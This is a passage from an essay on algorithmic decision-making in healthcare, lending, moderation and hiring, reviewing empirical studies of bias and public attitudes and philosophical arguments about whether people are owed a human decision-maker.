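A patient who needs $10,000 of care and receives 60 per cent of it costs $6,000, the same as a patient who needs $6,000 of care and receives all of it. Even a perfect forecast of *C* would rank the two equally. Anything that reduces *a*, such as a lack of transport or childcare, distrust of doctors, or discrimination by them, makes a sick person look healthier. Cost therefore reflects patients' circumstances as well as their need, and a hospital that checks only its cost forecasts will not detect the problem.

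Doctors who knew the patients could have corrected this, but they mostly did not. The hospital referred everyone who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw information from their records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so these figures do not reflect the doctors' judgement alone.

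Changing what the algorithm predicted did much more. The researchers used the same method to train one new algorithm to predict total cost and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first and 26.7 per cent under the second. The second was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that retraining on patients' biological data reduced the bias by 84 per cent, cutting the number of chronic conditions missed among Black patients from nearly 50,000 to fewer than 8,000.

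Here the hospital already had health records that it could use in place of costs, whereas no rule could help Ben because his lender's file contained nothing about the hospital. But illness counts are still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the improved algorithm could underestimate the needs of the people with the least access to care.

### A photograph for the doctor

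In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the photographs to his Google account, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material, and Google disabled the account. He lost access to his email, his phone number and his pictures of his son's first years. According to Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, he appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. It refused again after the police investigated him and found no crime had occurred.

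The software correctly identified a naked child in the pictures but missed why they were taken. Anscombe's example of the man at the pump illustrates this error, because photographing a naked child and showing a doctor an infection were the same act under two descriptions. A better image classifier might not have helped. Google said its human reviewers had also looked at the photographs and had not noticed a rash or redness, so people working from the images alone missed their purpose too.

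The father's explanation would have shown why he took the pictures, and he could support it with medical records. Google had some reason for caution, because an abuser could also claim to be taking pictures for a doctor, and wrongly believing him might leave a child in danger. That risk justifies asking for proof, but ignoring the proof once it arrives is much harder to justify. A rule that restored accounts after the police had cleared the owner would have resolved this case without requiring Google to trust anyone's word.

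Google's reviewers lacked context, but an employee who understands what someone meant may still lack the discretion to act on it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) recounts the experience of Viana Ferguson, who moderated posts for Facebook. Someone had posted a photograph of a Black child in a White family, with the caption "a home is not a home without a pet". There was no pet in the picture, and Ferguson saw at once that the post was racist. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered a meaning that arose from the picture and the caption together.

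### Loans with less human judgement

Discretion can also do harm, and a system that allows less of it may treat people better. In March 2020 the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided more than $800 billion in pandemic loans to small businesses. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size as a percentage of payroll. Lenders therefore did not need to predict whether a business would repay, but they had to choose whom to serve first, because some received 100 or even 1,000 times as many applications as usual.

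*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compared lenders that used software to check income and payroll with those that relied more on staff. Black-owned businesses received 26.5 per cent of the loans from highly automated online lenders, but only 3.3 per cent of those from small banks. Much of this gap is due not to prejudice but to other differences, such as automation making small loans cheaper to process and online lenders being able to serve districts with few bank branches. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from an online lender before adjustment for such differences, and 12.1 points more likely after it.

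Two further comparisons make prejudice a more likely explanation for part of the rest. Some small banks handed their loan processing to a software company while the programme was running. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses rose from 4.4 per cent by 6 percentage points, relative to similar banks that did not automate. With loan size, location and other characteristics held constant, the increase was still 4.3 points. The increase was larger in places with more racial hostility, which the researchers measured with racially biased Google searches, psychological tests and other indicators.

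The second comparison used about 280,000 completed applications from an online marketplace that sent them to lenders almost at random, so applicants could not choose their lender. Online lenders approved Black-owned businesses as often as others. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses, and applicants sent to these lenders were more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. Since the lenders could not lose money on a default, fear of default cannot explain the difference.

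The researchers mostly inferred owners' race from their names and locations, but loan officers could usually see the same clues, and the results held for borrowers who had stated their race. The researchers disclose in the article that one of them works for a company that analyses financial documents and supplied some of the data, and that another is an unpaid contractor there.

A longer conversation with loan officers might have made matters worse for these businesses by giving prejudiced staff more to react to. The file already contained the payroll figures that determined the loan, so better data was unnecessary. A different rule, such as requiring staff to process applications strictly in order of arrival, might have achieved some of the same benefit without software. The study therefore supports limiting discretion where a few recorded facts are enough to decide, and automation was one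 way to do that.

An ordinary lender also has to forecast repayment, and the record it uses may itself disadvantage the same applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher debts relative to their assets. Automated systems that are not given an applicant's race are less likely to approve them. Recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and factors the researchers could not observe explain at least part of the rest. Removing loan officers would therefore do little to narrow the gap, because it comes mainly from credit histories.

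### Who gets recorded

Credit histories, arrest files and medical bills also depend on how closely an institution was watching. The police cannot record an offence they never learn about, and a hospital cannot record the blood pressure of someone who does not visit.

In a 2020 commentary, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss a parole algorithm that ignores ethnic origin but counts previous offences. The count may still reflect past racial bias in policing. It may also reflect plea bargaining, because defendants are more likely to get a shorter sentence by pleading guilty than by arguing that they are innocent.

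Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit the same minor offence in a year. The police patrol the first district heavily and catch 30 of the offenders there, but only 10 in the second. Anyone who relies on arrests will think that residents of the first district are three times as likely to offend, although the true rate is 10 per cent in both. If the patrols stay the same, next year's arrests will seem to confirm this. A clean record is also slightly better evidence of good conduct in the first district, where 70 of the 970 residents without an arrest offended (7.2 per cent), than in the second, where 90 of 990 did (9.1 per cent).

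A conversation will not correct this, because someone from the first district can explain his own arrest but cannot supply the missing arrests of people elsewhere. Researchers might correct it by asking a sample of residents in both districts about offences the police missed. Kusner and Loftus recommend modelling how the data came about, so that analysts can estimate the bias instead of either discarding the data or accepting it as it is. They add that more data and automation are not the right response to some problems, and that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many ethical concerns about criminal justice unresolved.

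Welfare offices similarly know far more about people who claim benefits than about people who don't, so their data-matching finds discrepancies among claimants. Narayanan observes that systems for accusing people of welfare fraud have often used flawed data and given people no opportunity to appeal. One such system in the Netherlands led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021.

### Conduct that adapts to the record

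People who know what an institution counts may change what they do. This can be welcome, as in Jorgensen's example of the law school admission test.

Narayanan describes hiring software that scores job candidates on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

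Suppose shelves did predict performance at first. Of 100 applicants, 40 have a bookshelf behind them and 24 of those would do well in the job, compared with 18 of the other 60. The success rates are 60 and 30 per cent, so an employer could do better by preferring applicants with shelves. As word of the trick spreads, the software favours applicants who know it over better-qualified applicants who don't. Once everyone sits in front of a shelf, the success rate among applicants with shelves falls to 42 per cent, the rate for all applicants, and the shelf no longer helps the employer choose.

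New data would restore the employer's accuracy only until applicants found another trick. A rule that scored people on a sample of the work would last longer, because practising for it would make them better at the job. Kusner and Loftus think that if earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people strategically changed their behaviour, another algorithm would only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

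Narayanan's main objection would apply even if the scores were accurate. He thinks it demeans candidates to make their prospects depend on performing for a machine and guessing what will earn a high score. He notes that employers use these tools mostly to fill lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them.

People may also stop doing innocent things. A parent who has read about the father in San Francisco might hesitate to photograph a child's infection, even when a nurse asks for a picture. The doctor would have less information, and Google's error count would not include the case.

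## What people say about being judged by their records

Americans generally prefer to have a person rather than a program decide about them, but how strongly depends on the decision. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 people in the United States one of four imaginary cases, in which a company decides about a job application, a mortgage rate, a prison sentence or a health insurance premium. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a human to make the judgement and for an automated system to make it. The table shows the share who rated each one somewhat or completely acceptable.

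| Decision | Human | Automated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| Insurance | 49% | 48% | 1 (not statistically significant) |

The gap is smaller for prison sentences because fewer than half of the participants accepted even a human decision. They may have disliked any company influencing a sentence. In the insurance case, perhaps they objected to paying more for a risk of heart disease, whoever estimated it.

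Those who favoured humans often said a person could look beyond the numbers. One mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may not have a long credit history. Another said a human could consider how someone got into past trouble and whether their position had since improved, as Ana's has. The remark in the title, "People can change, and patterns can be broken," came from a participant who had read the prison case.

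Participants also feared human bias. They worried about employees who judge by race or appearance, favour applicants like themselves, have sales quotas to meet or are in a bad mood. They also worried that someone whose relative had been a victim of crime might sentence too harshly. One participant thought an automated system would treat everyone equally because it "is not racist", while others expected it to learn past discrimination and make it harder to see by appearing neutral.

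Many of these reasons concern accuracy. When Bosri and colleagues made participants choose between an accurate system that favoured one group and an even-handed system that was often wrong, 68 to 80 per cent chose options that put accuracy first. In the hiring case, though, the favoured group was brunettes, and people might be less tolerant of racial bias. The ratings also don't show what people were objecting to. Someone who wants a human to decide because a human would find out about Ana's new job is objecting to the record, and might accept a program that could read her employment contract.

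### Reduced to a percentage

In an earlier British study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people to think aloud while reading about computers that refused loans and promotions, set car insurance prices, froze bank accounts and removed passengers from overbooked flights. Every case ended badly for the person concerned. The title phrase came from a participant who complained that the computer had ignored a man's actual ability. Another said that a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, not at other people who had failed to.

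Some participants were more comfortable when the computer judged people by their own past. One agreed with refusing a loan to someone in debt because he had already shown that he could not pay it back. That inference also relies on a generalisation about other people, as Ben's 57 payments out of 60 illustrated, but it may feel different because it holds the applicant to something he did. Participants also thought a refusal was more deserved if the applicant could have acted differently. One pointed out that nobody could tell from the loan file why a borrower had defaulted, and that he might have become terminally ill.

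The interviews covered only 19 people, all from one affluent university city, so they show what kinds of objection exist but not how common they are. In an online experiment, 65 people compared four explanations of the same refusal. One described a similar past customer who had gone on to have an accident or default. Another stated how different the applicant's details would have had to be for a better result. Participants rated the process as less fair after the first explanation than after the second, although in the car insurance case they were always told that the computer had learned from thousands of other drivers. In a larger study, where each participant saw only one kind of explanation, most of the differences between explanations disappeared. A lender might therefore make its forecasts seem fairer by never mentioning other borrowers, even if it still bases the forecasts on them.

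### The record or the machine

Researchers have to vary the numbers and the computer separately to find out which one people object to. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) did this in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, with 1,654 employees of a large private university. Each employee read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would run it, and it would consider either measurable things, such as hours worked, or qualities such as leadership and potential.

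On a seven-point fairness scale, the staff gave the algorithm 3.35 and the human team 3.52. They gave processes based on measurable things 3.30 and those based on personal qualities 3.58. Both effects are small, and the difference in size between them could be due to chance. The effects added together, so the staff rated an algorithm that used only measurable things least fair and a human team that considered personal qualities fairest. People therefore seem to object both to an incomplete record and to the absence of a human, and completing the record does not remove the second objection.

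Disappointment with the result does not explain the preference for humans either. In another experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half of its workforce. They rated promotions as fairer than layoffs, but rated managers as fairer than an algorithm in both cases, by 4.92 to 4.21 on average. They believed the algorithm would consider more factors than the managers but pay less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

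Letting employees explain their figures to an algorithm did not make its review seem as fair as a manager's. Newman and colleagues described to 197 students a performance review in which employees record a video about the challenges they faced, to put their figures in context. Some students read that a manager would assess the video and the figures, and others that an algorithm would. Students rated the review 4.35 for fairness with the manager and 3.87 with the algorithm. Ana might also feel that uploading her contract to a program was less fair than showing it to a person, even if the program raised her score correctly.

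Giving people a small role in the decision helped little. When a human resources team could adjust an algorithm's bonuses by up to 10 per cent, people rated the process much like one run by the algorithm alone. When the team made the decision itself and could consult the algorithm, they rated the process much like a purely human one. A clerk who can change Ben's 580 points by only a few would probably not reassure him.

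Newman and colleagues think that participants in most of their experiments worried more about inaccuracy than about disrespect, since participants were unlikely to feel a strong tie to the organisation involved. The evidence for this is weak. To measure how far the students thought a process reduced people to numbers, the researchers asked them whether it would "just reduce me to a number" and whether it would lose information about their performance, then combined the answers. The first question is at least partly about dignity and the second is about accuracy, so the combined score can't be used to tell which mattered more.

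### Patients who feel unique

Medical patients have a similar worry. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use health care from a machine than from a human, and would pay less for it. They propose that this is due to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about a patient's characteristics and circumstances. They also found more resistance among people who considered themselves more unique. The resistance due to this concern disappeared when the machine's care was described as personalised, when it only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was somebody else.

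The last of these results has two possible explanations. People may see themselves as exceptions but be content for others to follow the rule, which would be partiality rather than a principle about how to treat patients. Or they may know their own circumstances better, and so notice more of what a machine could miss. In that case, they would probably also object on behalf of a stranger whose story they had heard.

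Resistance to medical machines also has limits. In three of the experiments, participants chose between a human and a machine for skin cancer screening, emergency assessment or pacemaker surgery, with information about how well each performed. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the results and found that, on average, participants preferred the machine in all six comparisons where it outperformed the human, though less strongly than they would have preferred an equally superior human. Longoni and colleagues replied that they see resistance to machines as one consideration that people weigh against others. On that view, a patient who feels neglected by a machine may still choose it.

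### What an appeal is worth

People who care about both accuracy and procedure may want procedures only because procedures correct mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each person made eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems that differed at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and what applicants could do about it. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

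| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human re-reviews rejected applications | 15.6 |
| Applicants can have a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
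| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value job seekers placed on an appeal changed by less than 3 points as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected went from 10 to 30 per cent. If appeals overturned half of the wrong rejections, they would help 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants at the lower error rate and 150 at the higher one. Job seekers who wanted an appeal only for the chance of overturning a wrong rejection should therefore value it about three times as much at the higher rate. On that basis, given the average of 15.6 points, its value would have risen from about 8 points to about 23. The opt-out and the audit also kept roughly the same value, and human involvement became slightly less valuable at the highest error rate.

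This result counts against the idea that people want an appeal only to correct errors. But job seekers were not told how well the appeals worked, and may have expected a company with a bad system to run bad appeals too. The lowest error rate in the survey was 10 per cent, so the result also cannot show that anyone would want to appeal against a system that never made mistakes.

The survey promised that a human would review the application again on appeal, but not necessarily that the applicant would be heard. A second clerk who rereads Ben's three missed payments will learn nothing about the hospital. Wang and colleagues cite older experiments in which people judged a decision as fairer if they had been able to speak, even when they spoke too late to change it. They also cite two studies of lending in which human involvement mattered less. In one, adding a human supervisor did not affect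 how fair people thought a loan decision was, although they valued explanations and the chance to contest it. In the other, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

### From preference to justification

These studies are good evidence about which kinds of treatment people experience as unfair or demeaning. That gives institutions one reason to avoid such treatment, since resentment is unpleasant and can be costly. The university staff expected to feel less attached to an employer that used the algorithm. In a survey of people already at work, *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, algorithmic evaluation was linked to lower job satisfaction mainly through a feeling of dehumanisation, and less through workload. (The survey shows an association, so unhappy employees may also be quicker to feel dehumanised.)

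Whether people are right to feel wronged is a separate question. Suppose the lender asks Ben to write down why he missed his payments, then deletes his answer unread. If he is like the people in the older experiments, he may think the process fairer than if nobody had asked, but he has been deceived and is no better off. Describing an unchanged program as "personalised" might have a similar effect. An institution can improve its fairness ratings without giving anyone more of what they are owed. People can also accept poor treatment because they have never known anything better.

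A preference can also rest on a mistake. Many participants wanted a human to decide because they expected one to use personal information well, but most of the bail judges who departed from an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. Anyone who would change their mind on learning this was relying on a claim about accuracy, which researchers can test without a survey. Other preferences deserve no weight. If most of a bank's customers preferred a White loan officer, their preference would give the bank no reason to provide one.

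A better argument for taking the surveys seriously is that some acts are disrespectful partly because people understand them that way, as when someone turns their back on a person who is speaking. Leaving a decision to a program may have come to express that the applicant is not worth anyone's time, and how applicants take it is evidence of whether it has. This would not settle what lenders owe applicants, because customs can be unreasonable. Surveys record what people endorse, which may differ from what they could reasonably endorse, the standard used in the philosophical accounts discussed earlier.

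If disrespect depends partly on custom, who answers the survey matters a great deal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2022 finding that data on the perceived fairness of algorithms came almost entirely from Western democracies. Attitudes also vary with the task. According to the review, people judge humans and algorithms about equally fair at scheduling work, but think algorithms less fair at hiring. Students in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* rated AI as a fairer grader than their teachers because they thought its grading more transparent, though they may have been thinking of particular teachers rather than teachers in general.

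Most participants in the other studies compared a program with a human they had to imagine, and an attentive human is easy to imagine. A real applicant may get a hurried clerk, or wait three weeks for an appeal that the survey presented as free. A real refusal could also make people care more about procedure, since earlier research found that fair procedures matter most to those who get bad results. One experiment by Newman and colleagues came closer to real conditions, because its 213 students believed they were about to record interviews that could lead to jobs. Telling them in detail what the evaluator would look for made a human evaluator seem fairer, but did not make an algorithm seem fairer.

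Real behaviour would not settle whether people accept the practice either. In the study by Wang and colleagues, job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of the practice at only 2.85. Some people who think it illegitimate will apply anyway because they need work. An employer that looked only at its record of applications could easily mistake those applications for consent.

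## What a human decision-maker is supposed to add

Many people in the surveys wanted a human to decide because a human might discover what the record left out, but a program can make some of the same inquiries. Suppose Ben's lender messages every borrower it is about to refuse, asks whether anything prevented them from making the payments they missed, and gives them a link to upload documents. Ben sends his discharge letter, and the program confirms that the three instalments he missed fell due during his hospital stay. His estimated risk falls from 30 to 8 per cent, and he gets the loan without any employee taking part.

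Suppose the lender has clerks review its refusals but shows them only the payment history. Among 300 refused borrowers, 100 resemble Ana, 100 Ben and 100 Carl, with default risks of 10, 10 and 70 per cent. If the clerks approve 60 of them, they will on average pick 20 of each, because they can't tell them apart. Of those 60, 18 will default, the same 30 per cent as among the borrowers they turned away. The clerks are more lenient than the scorecard, but they can't single out borrowers like Ben. If they could telephone the borrowers and obtain documents, they could approve the 200 who resemble Ana and Ben, and about 20 of those would default.

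A reviewer can sometimes spot an error in the record itself. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Someone eventually investigated the result and found the mistake. A human official who simply accepted the flag would still have refused her, so the benefit came from the investigation.

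An inadequate record is therefore a reason to inquire further. Anyone who argues that a human must also make the decision has to name something people do with the results that programs cannot or should not do. The usual candidates are finding exceptions, hearing the person, giving reasons and answering for the decision.

### Finding exceptions

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines individual justice as the idea that institutions should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this aim. A scorecard, or any other model that learns from past cases, can't serve it because it generalises from them.

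People generalise too, as Chiao argued about bail judges, so a human clerk cannot provide individual justice if it rules out all generalisation. It may be more realistic to ask the decision-maker to recognise a relevant fact even when no earlier case contained it. Suppose a borrower missed three payments because her bank mistook her for a criminal of the same name and froze her account. The lender may have no data on such borrowers, but a clerk can still work out that she could not reach her money, that the freeze has ended, and that the rule about missed payments was not meant for someone like her.

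A scorecard cannot reason like this, but a language model given her letter could produce much the same argument. The model would be generalising from the text it was trained on, but the clerk also learned about frozen accounts from other people. A lender could test, at least in part, whether a model finds exceptions as well as a clerk does. It could give both of them letters from past borrowers whose later payments it knows, and count how often each was right to depart from the score. Both would need the letter, an understanding of what the rule is for, and permission to approve someone who fails it, and the clerk would also need enough time to read.

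Since a lender cannot afford to have clerks read everything, it has to choose which cases they see. One method is to refer those in which the program is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two versions of it under British law. In "selective abstention", the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a human decides unaided. In "selective friction", the human sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted risk *p* is

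H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 when the predicted risk is 0 or 100 per cent, and 1 when the predicted risk is 50 per cent. If Ben's lender refers every case with an entropy above 0.8, it refers every case with a predicted risk between about 24 and 76 per cent.

| Predicted risk of default | Entropy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
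| 8% | 0.40 | The program approves |
| 30% | 0.88 | A clerk decides |
| 90% | 0.47 | The program refuses |

Ben's case goes to a clerk because his predicted risk is 30 per cent. But if he had been ill for longer and missed eight payments, the program might have put his risk at 90 per cent and refused him without a referral, even though his excuse would have been just as good. Entropy measures how close a prediction is to even odds, not whether the program lacks an important fact, so the method is likely to miss people whose records are both bad and misleading.

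Selective abstention, which refers uncertain cases to a person, may also treat groups differently. Sargeant and colleagues point out that lenders often have less data on groups they have historically underserved, so predictions about members of those groups tend to be more uncertain. Those applicants would wait longer and depend more on the habits of individual loan officers. Binns similarly warns that applying human judgement unevenly may distribute individual justice unequally. The referral could help or burden an applicant, depending on who reads the file and whether they can find out anything new. Sargeant and colleagues think friction is easier to defend legally than abstention, because it does not discard the prediction or create a separate process, but they are unsure whether it improves decisions. For example, the Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence required five written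 warnings to accompany any COMPAS report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and the score has already influenced them.

The lender could also let borrowers request a review. Ben knows about the hospital and the program has no information about it, so he is a better guide to whether his case is exceptional than any measure of uncertainty. Some borrowers will not ask, perhaps because they are ashamed or don't know that they have a good excuse, so the lender would do well to invite requests.

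### Hearing the person

One purpose of a hearing is to find exceptions. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a hearing also respects a person's dignity. He contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Officials can inspect a house and act on what they find, but a person has their own view of what they did and what the rule requires, and Waldron thinks a legal system should let them present it and pay attention to it.

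By this argument, Carl is as entitled to a hearing as Ben is. Carl has no excuse, but he may want to argue that the lender's new fee was unlawful or that its penalty is too harsh. Waldron writes about courts and other tribunals, which can impose penalties and burdens on people whether or not they agree, so his argument applies more clearly to a welfare office that demands repayment of a debt, as in Robodebt, than to a lender that declines to offer a new loan.

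Paying attention to someone is also a skill. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026), van Grunsven draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that a good judge has to see the defendant as a particular person with a rich life of their own. People keep changing as they deal with others, so anyone who has a "fixed picture" of somebody misperceives them. For this reason, van Grunsven is mostly pessimistic about using AI to decide legal cases. A credit score of 580 looks like a fixed picture, even if the lender updates it every month.

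However, some of her own examples give us reason not to assume that a human listener will do better. Non-autistic people have long misread autistic people's gestures and expressions as meaningless, and she describes similar failures towards disabled, elderly and Black people, among others. Communication devices have sometimes led others to recognise non-speaking autistic people as people with thoughts and feelings worth attending to. An autistic borrower might well get a fairer assessment by typing to a program than by meeting a clerk who thinks he is being evasive.

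An experiment in recruitment suggests that machines can at least conduct interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes how a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and 17 per cent more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring. Among applicants who could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI.

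These applicants knew they were competing for a job and were not trying to explain an illness or a debt, so the preference may not hold for people in trouble. The experiment is good evidence that a program can gather the information a decision-maker needs, but it tested the program only as an interviewer and so doesn't show whether a program should make the decision.

A similar program could telephone Ben and ask follow-up questions when he mentioned the hospital. It would work from what the real Ben said, unlike the simulated Ben, who guessed that he had lost his job. It could do this for a million customers, at whatever hour suited them. It might misunderstand Ben, so he should be able to read and correct its summary before anyone relies on it. Carl could have another language model write him a moving story, so the program should ask everyone for documents.

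Whether Ben would then have had a hearing depends on what hearings are for. If the purpose is to bring his facts and arguments into the decision, a program that can change the result may be enough. If the purpose is for somebody to take in his point of view, a sceptic will say that he has not had a hearing, because no person has listened to him. The lender could serve both purposes by having a person read the transcript and decide, as the recruiters did. That person would need the power to change the result and would have to hear from Ben before it took effect. They would also have to read the transcript, which the lender cannot ensure if it gives them three minutes per borrower.

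### Giving reasons

If the lender tells Ben why it refused him, he can check the facts and decide whether to appeal. This works only if the reason it gives him is the actual reason for the refusal.

Simple programs are better than people at giving accurate reasons for their decisions. Ben can see from the scorecard that he has 580 points and needs 600, and that with two missed payments he would have had 620, and he can check the arithmetic himself. A clerk who refuses Ben because of his accent may write "poor payment history" and sincerely believe it. Complex models are harder to explain, and a language model asked to justify a refusal can write a fluent paragraph that has little to do with what caused it. Huq treats opacity as a problem with human minds as well as machines. The demand for accurate reasons therefore favours simple rules and does not by itself favour a human.

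But "you missed three payments" only explains the refusal. Ben will want the lender to justify its rule by saying why payments he missed while in hospital should count against him. The lender might reply that checking excuses would cost more than the lost business is worth, or it might have to admit that nobody had thought about hospitals. A program could print either answer and even argue for the first, but the lender's managers would still have to decide whether they accepted the argument and were willing to keep the rule.

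A reviewer who gives reasons of this second sort needs to know the purpose of the rule and be able to contact the people who can change it. Otherwise the reviewer may help Ben but leave the next hospital patient to make the same complaint. The lender needs people somewhere in the organisation to do this, though not necessarily for every application.

### Answering for the decision

Institutions can be legally liable for automated mistakes. A court can order the lender to compensate Ben, and a regulator can fine it, whether or not an employee looked at his file. Some philosophers and lawyers want more than legal liability.

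Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people should be judged by others who could themselves be judged. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. A program cannot meet this condition because it has no liberty or home to lose. They see this requirement as part of treating citizens as equals in a democracy, so it would be a reason to keep human judges even if machines became more accurate.

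Many human decision-makers are also unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they judge. A lender's head of risk will probably never need a hardship scheme, and a clerk in a welfare office may never have claimed a benefit. Roles can also be reversed by applying a rule to the people responsible for it. If the lender used the same scorecard for its own directors' loans, the directors would have a personal reason to care about its mistakes, though the program that refused Ben would still have nothing at stake. The argument for role reversal works best for juries, whose members come from the public they judge, and is much less persuasive for consumer credit.

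Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that someone must take responsibility for a grave decision even when it is correct. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer denies cover for a treatment that would save a patient, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who understands what the decision will mean for that person's life and endorses it anyway. Susienka connects this to the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. An official who merely reports a program's output has not endorsed the decision. In her view, AI cannot endorse a decision either, because it lacks self-consciousness and the vulnerability that people share.

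Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to impose the same mandatory sentence for the fiftieth time may start to doubt the law, whereas a program could keep applying it without any doubts. Officials who no longer make hard decisions may lose the habit of asking whether their rules are right. Susienka links this to the philosopher John Dewey's view that democracy declines when people stop feeling any real responsibility for their society.

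Susienka does not think it is enough to let a human override the machine. She quotes a Council of Europe report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. Someone responsible for a decision therefore needs real authority over it, good knowledge of the case, and few enough other cases to think about it properly. It would probably also help if they had to tell the affected person the decision themselves.

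Providing these conditions is easier than checking that they work. An auditor can count a judge's cases but can't observe whether the judge felt the gravity of each one. A prejudiced judge may also feel that gravity deeply and still pass an unjust sentence. Suppose a program wrongly detained 50 of every 1,000 defendants and conscientious judges wrongly detained 80. It would be hard to explain to the additional 30 people why a judge's sense of responsibility justified their time in jail. Susienka's argument is more convincing when humans and machines are about equally accurate. She leaves the public to deliberate about which cases should carry a right to a human decision.

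Her examples also involve special duties, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. Lenders have no comparable duty to everyone who applies for a loan. Repossessing Ben's home is closer to her examples than refusing him credit is. Learning that Ben had been in hospital gave the lender good reason to change its estimate of his risk, so she goes too far when she writes that probability reveals nothing about any individual case.

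### The case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq concludes nearly the opposite, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of a right to a human decision. He considers whether such a right could rest on overall accuracy, on people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, on the claim that machine decisions are insufficiently reasoned or individualised, or on the harmful side effects of machine decisions. He finds that none justifies a general right. His argument covers decisions that institutions make in large numbers with plenty of past data to draw on, including welfare and hiring decisions, as well as the predictions used in bail and sentencing. It does not cover most of what courts decide at trial.

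Huq also questions how different the two kinds of decision are, because people choose a program's data, the outcome it predicts and the score that counts as a pass. He suggests that the dispute is about when humans take part, not whether they do. The managers who set the lender's pass mark at 600 made a human decision about Ben, but they made it before he applied. Nobody took part once the facts of his own case were available.

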